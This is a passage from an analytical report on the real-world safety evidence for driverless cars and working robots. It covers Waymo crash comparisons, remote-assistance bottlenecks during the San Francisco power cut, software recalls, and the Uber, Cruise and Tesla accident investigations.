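There is little evidence of how these systems perform on physical robots. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* leaves tests on real robots to future work. *RoboSafe* describes two demonstrations with a small arm. In one, the arm would have swung a knife, and in the other it would have dropped a wooden block on a figure lying below. The safeguard stopped the arm both times after it had picked up the object, but two demonstrations are too few to establish a success rate. SafeGate's evaluation also included a physical robot, but SafeGate mainly judges commands before the robot starts planning, so the evaluation provides little evidence about monitoring and recovery.

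A manufacturer could start collecting better evidence cheaply by running the layer in shadow mode. It would connect the layer to a robot that already works under other safeguards, and record what the layer would have blocked or interrupted without letting the layer act. Comparing this record with what happened would give the false-alarm rate that the simulations lack. To measure missed violations, the manufacturer could stage some, for instance by moving a dummy into the robot's path.

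## Records from driverless cars and working robots

Most of the tests described so far used simulators or a few hundred attempts on a laboratory robot. Driverless taxis have a much longer record from ordinary traffic. By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The public data contain far less about how often a car was unsure, asked for help or stopped in the wrong place.

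### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

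Waymo updates this comparison on a public website. Its benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the counties where its cars operate and gives more weight to the areas where they drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32% that go unreported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They compared the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that met this test with human drivers' crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

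| Source and outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo, any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

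Waymo also had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared only with human drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

The size of the benefit depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 for the urban area. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference, and much of the rest probably comes from the extra weight it gives to busy streets. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco,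 and 3% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury than if humans had been driving. The human average that Waymo is compared with also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't show that the car drives as well as an attentive person. Still, Waymo reports about 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies roughly three instead of 58, a gap too large to be due to chance.

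### Why crash rates do not measure the monitor

A low crash rate could come from good sensors, cautious driving, easy routes, remote staff or a runtime monitor that prevents accidents at the last moment. Suppose that one car would have ten injury crashes per million miles without its monitor, which prevents 93.3% of them. Another car would have one per million miles without its monitor, which prevents 33% of them. Both cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but the first depends on its monitor far more.

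A company could separate these effects by replaying recorded drives in a simulator with the monitor switched off. Waymo uses crash rates only as a check after deployment. It uses a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release.

Crash data can, however, be used to test one objection to cautious machines, that a car that brakes or stops unexpectedly will be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found no sign that the caution of Waymo's cars causes more rear-end crashes overall. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo ran into another vehicle twice. The rate at which Waymo's cars were struck from behind was 40% lower than for human drivers, though chance could explain that difference. The data do not show what happens when a car stops in a traffic lane and stays there.

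### How often cars ask for help

When a driverless car can't decide how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the car's camera images and gives advice. The car normally keeps control of the steering and brakes. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how often their cars request this help. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

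Staffing figures give a rough upper limit on the average time assistants spend helping with each ride. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is about 706,000 minutes of staff time a week. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride could have used at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. These figures don't show whether most rides need a few seconds of help or a few rides need a lot.

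Markey's office focused on connection delays. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, while May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Such delays matter more when a person drives the car remotely, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles per hour, than when a stationary car needs guidance. In that case, the main problem is how long it takes for someone to become available.

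Records of cars that stop are slightly better. California requires larger robotaxi operators to report stoppage events, defined as stops of at least two minutes when the car can't proceed without outside help. For the second quarter of 2026, the state filing from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has 935 rows for driverless stoppages and 50,433 for driverless trips, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*. That is about one stoppage row for every 54 trips, but the ratio is only a rough indication because a row may not be a separate event and a car may also stop between trips.

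### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. The timeline below combines Waymo's account to the state's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

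| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Traffic lights fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable difficulty for several hours | Waymo |
| After 14:18 | Firefighters heading to the substation have to move a Waymo that blocks the way | City |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers take longer | Waymo |
| After 17:14 | A stationary Waymo blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | City |
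| 17:43 to 17:53 | A Waymo blocks a fire crew's route, and a dispatcher waits on hold with the company | City |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of its cars | Waymo |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak | City |

The company confirmed that the surge in requests delayed its cars. Some waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a public hearing by the county transport agency SFCTA.

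Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark lights, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of those intersections without a long stop. But the cars that got stuck caused serious obstruction. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, including one vehicle that was 41 minutes late.

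The backlog also affected emergency dispatchers trying to clear the streets. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. The city thinks its incident count is too low because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. The city also can't always separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

None of this would appear in a crash rate, even though a car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes may do more harm than one that dents a bumper.

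### When a whole fleet is unsure at once

"Stop or ask when unsure" works if cars become unsure at different times. A power cut makes hundreds of cars unsure for the same reason, and the remote staff then become a bottleneck. A simple model shows how abruptly this can happen. Let *N* be the number of cars, *c* the number of assistants, *s* the time an answer takes and *T* the driving time between one answer and the next question. Once all the assistants are constantly busy, each car gets an answer every *Ns*/*c* minutes on average, so its average wait is

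*W* = *Ns*/*c* − *T* − *s*.

Suppose that 20 assistants serve 800 cars and each answer takes half a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once an hour. The assistants receive about 13 questions a minute and could answer 40, so they are idle two-thirds of the time and the cars hardly wait. During a blackout, each car asks after every five minutes of driving. The assistants need 20 minutes to answer all 800 cars once, so a car averages 20 minutes from one answer to the next. It spends 5 of those minutes driving, half a minute being answered and the other 14.5 waiting.

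Even if the cars asked questions half as often, they would still wait 9.5 minutes. To remove the queue, the company would need either 73 assistants or cars that could drive almost 20 minutes between questions. The real queue could be worse than in this model, because a waiting car also blocks others. Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately can't easily work out that order.

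The queue also affects when a robot should ask for help. The kitchen robot's 95% threshold was based on a question taking 30 seconds. If an answer takes 15 minutes, asking takes longer than cleaning up a broken glass, so a robot should consider the expected wait before deciding whether to ask. A car at a dark intersection still has to ask, because a mistake could kill someone. It should ask before it reaches the intersection, or wait somewhere out of the way.

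Smith wants a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, so that a car stopped in a live traffic lane would not qualify. This change is sensible because, although stopping in the lane may reduce one car's risk of a crash, a hundred cars doing it together can block ambulances.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about failed traffic lights suddenly increase. The company can now also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. The alert is in effect a runtime monitor for the whole fleet, and it uses the fact that many simultaneous requests usually have a common cause.

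Marking an area should help in the next power cut, but it does so by letting cars decide more on their own and send fewer questions to assistants. The safety of this change depends on how often the assistants' answers had prevented a mistake, and Waymo has not disclosed how often assistants intervene. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representatives at the March 2026 hearing also couldn't say how many extra staff had been hired for surges.

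Both changes could fail in an emergency that takes down the mobile network, because cars then can't ask for help or receive the blackout marking. Philip Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, told Fortune (2025) that the December problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Companies could provide part of that proof by simulating a day when every car asks for help at once and gets no answer.

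### Errors that a whole fleet repeats

A driverless car doesn't request help when it makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because it could allow them to pass stopped school buses, which is illegal when the bus has its stop sign out. Cameras on school buses in Austin had recorded 19 such passes since the start of the school year that the cars' own checks had failed to prevent. Some happened after Waymo had updated the software to correct the problem.

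A monitor that checks whether the car is following its plan can't detect that the plan is illegal. Crash statistics also don't count cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, however dangerous that is for children crossing the road. Remote staff are not a reliable second check either. According to Senator Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo had passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

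Zoox has had similar problems, and in July 2026 it recalled the software on 105 robotaxis. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. One of the cars had braked and stopped near a fire in June. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the update added smoke detection. A confidence threshold is little help against a gap in sensing coverage like this one or a blocked camera view.

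An earlier Zoox recall covered 332 vehicles that sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. The software had been in use for nine months, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), but every vehicle on public roads had the corrected version by 19 December 2025. When vehicles share software, both errors and repairs spread across the fleet. The recall count measures how many vehicles had the faulty software, not how often it failed.

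### Robots at work

Injury records for robots are older but less detailed. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. Most involved stationary robots that struck a worker while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) found 77 accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving stationary robots and 23 involving mobile robots. Finger amputations were common in accidents with stationary robots, and leg and foot fractures in those with mobile robots.

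These figures support the old practice of keeping people away from a moving arm and cutting its power before repairs. They are weak evidence about VLAs, because most industrial robots in those years followed fixed programs. Calculating accident rates would also require the number of hours people worked near robots.

Companies that make humanoids have mostly published how much work the robots did. In November 2025, Figure reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 parts. Agility Robotics reported that its humanoid, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Digit worked in an area separated from people, so its record can't show how well a humanoid detects a person who steps into its path.

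Even 1,250 hours without an injury would be weak evidence of safety, because by the same calculation as for deaths per mile, it would rule out only injury rates above about one per 400 hours. American factories report roughly three injuries per 200,000 hours of human work, or about one per 70,000 hours. Falls and emergency stops are more frequent than injuries, so their hourly rates would be informative much sooner, especially if companies also reported how close people were.

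### The records that are missing

Without mileage data, even detailed crash reports can't show how safe a fleet is. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate. They recommend that every company report its mileage by month and place. They also want crash reports to distinguish remote driving from remote advice, which the federal database currently combines.

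Stops and near misses are harder to study because companies treat much of the data as confidential. Waymo first withheld the number of stops during the power cut, then released it three weeks later, but the city still doesn't know where each stop happened or how long it lasted. California requires reports on disengagements, in which a test car's automation hands over control, but the California DMV says the requirement doesn't apply to cars operating under deployment permits, including those in Waymo's commercial service. The state has proposed replacing these reports with other measures, such as traffic violations recorded by the police.

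Confidence logs would be the most useful addition, but companies almost never publish them. For each request to a remote assistant, a log could record the car's confidence, the action it proposed, the assistant's answer, the waiting time and the outcome. Researchers could then measure calibration on real streets and calculate how often a request prevented a mistake or only held up traffic. To find errors made with high confidence, they would also need a random sample of decisions in which the car did not ask for help.

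## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators can use a vehicle's logs to time each step of a failure to within a fraction of a second. Fleet records show how often driverless cars crash but seldom explain why a particular check failed. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before it killed her. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her while pulling over. A third investigation, into Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust, is still open.

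### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV equipped with Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route with one operator at the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Radar detected the woman first, and the system then classified her using lidar, a laser scanner.

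| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
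| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; the system recognizes an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel at 39 mph |

The system reported no sensor failure, but it predicted the pedestrian's path incorrectly. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving sideways. It could predict that someone would cross between crosswalks only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

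The SUV's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The SUV was almost 50 metres from the point of impact when the lidar first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop.

The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty. A cautious system could have slowed down whenever the label of an object near its lane kept changing, though it would sometimes have slowed unnecessarily. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this estimate when its engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

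### One second without braking

When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the system could no longer avoid a collision after the delay, it would slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

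When the delay began, the SUV was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, or to 24 mph if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. That would have required removing both the delay and the limit on how quickly braking could build up. If only the delay had been removed, the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

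Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. Its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of the 25 followed unnecessary braking. A one-second pause might be sensible for a robot deciding whether to retry a grasp, but the SUV in Tempe travelled about 19 metres in that time.

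The delay also relied on the operator being attentive, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

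An earlier alert might have helped. The system sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes before the crash, it had signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The NTSB also criticized Uber for removing a second operator from its test cars and for rarely reviewing recordings that could show whether operators were watching the road.

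When Uber's system was driving, it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because both systems had radars on the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In a simulation by Volvo, its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, the SUV hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the SUV was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the function.

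Even so, they are good evidence that a separate protective layer could have made a difference in Tempe. They also show that engineers who add such a layer have to prevent interference between the sensors and decide which brake command takes priority. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own system was driving.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

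Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with the authorities. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel was not fully independent, since its clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two reports.

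| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane; it predicts that she will be clear in time and speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian point to a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead; braking now would avoid any contact |
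| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded driving mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

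Quinn Emanuel emphasized that the robotaxi would not have hit the pedestrian if the Nissan had not hit her first. Koopman agrees but argues that a driverless car must be able to respond to other people's mistakes. Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track her through the collision with the Nissan, although Exponent found that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. This disagreement concerns only the robotaxi's first impact and doesn't explain why the car moved again after stopping.

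### When the fallback does the harm

The robotaxi was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a reasonable response to a minor side impact in a busy lane. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, Exponent found that the car had wrongly identified where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. These errors led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

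A side camera on the car showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view close to the vehicle. The software diagnosed the impact from the objects it had been tracking just beforehand, and it had last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact.

A car's perception of its surroundings is especially unreliable just after it hits someone, because the person may be in a blind zone. The most important check here was therefore a rule to stay put after a collision until someone had confirmed that nobody was under the car. Koopman also thinks the car should at least have needed a remote assistant's permission to move. It started moving again one twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote assistant had connected.

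Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a trivial bump. That seems acceptable because collisions are rare and, unlike the confusion during the San Francisco power cut, are unlikely to involve a whole fleet at once. The rule would need exceptions for cars that stop somewhere dangerous.

This case also shows why an undo function can't replace checking beforehand. Once the car had started to drag the woman, driving back along the same path would have injured her further. The car began an irreversible action, pulling over, without confirming that its path was clear.

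One runtime monitor did limit the harm. The trapped pedestrian made a front wheel spin, and the software detected that the car was not moving as expected. Without this monitor, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The monitor worked without identifying the cause, but five seconds passed between the wheel spin and the final stop, partly because the degraded mode slowed the car gradually instead of stopping it at once.

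The remote assistants seem to have realized almost immediately that the car had dragged someone, but Cruise's crisis team had to work this out for itself early the next morning. On 24 October, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

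Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car using only cameras while a human supervises. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a system meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. This system is in effect a runtime monitor for the sensors, and the US road safety agency is investigating whether it works.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency plans to analyse six more recent incidents.

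NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. It also told the agency that gaps in its data had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, so the true number of these crashes may be higher.

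In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how long FSD takes to recognize poor visibility and then to alert the driver. It also asked why Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less intrusive warning may annoy drivers less when it is false, but a driver watching the road is more likely to miss it.

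The warning has to come early enough for the driver to respond and stop. If a driver takes three seconds to respond, as Uber's operator did to the earlier alert, a car at 60 mph travels 80 metres in that time and needs another 51 to stop when braking at 7 m/s². If fog hides everything beyond 50 metres, a warning given only when a stopped vehicle appears comes far too late. The system has to warn the driver or slow down when the visible distance shrinks, even if the road still looks empty.

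Drivers also need to know that they may have to step in. The letter cites one post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and another in which the company wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. But a footnote on Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision. A driver who believes the posts has less reason to watch the road in fog.

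Tesla's answers were due in August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to explain any changes meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Such changes could involve the same trade-off as Uber's one-second delay. The inquiry still appeared to be open on 5 December 2026, and the agency had described the problem only as an "alleged defect".

### For and against relying on cameras alone

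Tesla's main argument is that more sensors can make a car less safe. The Chinese article *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, reports that Musk has said conflicting measurements create ambiguity, which is riskier than relying on one type of sensor. It adds that Tesla tried its own high-precision radar in some cars but dropped it because it made the combined signal noisier. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

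Most large Chinese carmakers combine several kinds of sensor, and 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar has become cheap enough for cars costing around 100,000 yuan. The argument for combining sensors is that radar and lidar can detect things that a camera misses. An expert at a lidar company added that rare conditions are a certainty for the driver who meets them, though the company has an interest in selling lidar.

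The Tempe crash offers some evidence for both positions. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before. The extra sensors therefore gained more than three seconds in the dark. But the software wasted that time, so extra sensors help only if the software combines their data well. Most classification changes came from the lidar alone, not from a conflict between sensors, so the case gives little support to Musk's specific argument.

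A conflict between sensors can also be useful. If radar detects a vehicle where the camera shows an empty road, the car can slow down or warn the driver without first determining which is right. This would cause some false alarms, for instance when radar picks up an overhead sign. The best argument for a second type of sensor is still that it can check the cameras independently, even if the driving software continues to use only camera images.

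The nine crashes don't prove that radar would have prevented any of them. The agency has asked for more material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant, but the title alone doesn't show what any tests found. Tesla's general safety statistics don't show whether radar would have helped either. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's claim that FSD is far safer than human driving "weak and misleading". A better test would send the same cars through fog and low sun with and without radar, and compare missed vehicles, false alarms and warning times.

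Until such results are available, a car that relies on cameras alone should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can reliably see. If it can't judge that distance, it should hand control to the driver before visibility becomes dangerously poor.

### Reported incidents with humanoid robots

The evidence on humanoids is much weaker. Yang and colleagues cite reports that a malfunction caused a Unitree H1 humanoid to lose control and damage equipment during testing in July 2025. They also cite a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure, alleged that the company's robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

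Neither case can support a conclusion about causes. The Unitree account rests on press reports, and "malfunction" could mean a fault in a sensor, a motor or the software. The lawsuit contains an allegation about what the robots could do, not a finding about an accident. Yang and colleagues include both among their "documented incidents" and conclude that errors can spread from one part of a system to another. Of the cases they describe, only the Cruise crash has a published technical analysis that supports this conclusion.

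To explain an incident like the Unitree one, investigators would need synchronized records of the sensor data, the model's commands, the joint movements and any attempt to stop the robot. With video alone, they usually can't tell whether the model issued a dangerous command or the motors failed to follow a safe one.

### The same requirements across the cases

| Requirement | Uber | Cruise | Tesla, inquiry still open |
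|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing coverage | Radar and lidar detected the pedestrian | A side camera showed her legs, but the lidar's view was partly blocked | Glare and airborne particles impaired the cameras |
| Confidence | Changing labels did not make the car slow down | The car acted on a wrong diagnosis of the impact | The system missed poor visibility or recognized it too late |
| Monitoring and interruption | Delayed response, late alert, distracted operator | Wheel-slip monitor ended the dragging; remote staff connected too late | Drivers got a late warning or none |
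| Reversibility | The car did not brake to soften an unavoidable impact | The car moved without checking underneath | Not a subject of the inquiry |

In both Tempe and San Francisco, the car had detected the pedestrian, but its software misinterpreted the data and acted on that interpretation as if it were certain. Missing sensor data was therefore not the main problem. Better sensing coverage matters more in the Tesla inquiry, although an earlier warning might also have helped there.

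People were supposed to be the last safeguard in all three cases, but they had almost no time to act. Uber's operator got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, Cruise's remote staff connected to a car that was already moving, and some Tesla drivers got a warning just before the crash. A company that relies on human intervention should therefore have to show that a person will be available and how much time they will have to respond.

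### What a single case can establish

One well-documented accident is enough to disprove a general claim. After the San Francisco accident, no company can argue in a safety case that pulling over after a collision always reduces risk. The Tempe accident likewise disproves the assumption that a human operator will make up for a delay in braking.

Investigators can't tell from one accident how often the same mechanism occurs. They study crashes because someone was hurt, so they don't see when the same design worked. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre may have cleared the road safely after many minor collisions, and Uber's delay may have prevented many needless emergency stops. The published findings contain no counts of either. Calculating a rate from the nine Tesla crashes would also require knowing how far FSD has driven in poor visibility.

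Hindsight also makes it easy to overestimate a remedy. Volvo's simulation suggests that its emergency braking would probably have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, but it does not show how often the system would have braked unnecessarily on the same route. To find out, a company would have to record every time a safeguard acts or holds back, including when nothing happens. For Uber's delay, that would mean logging each suppressed braking command and checking later whether the hazard was real.
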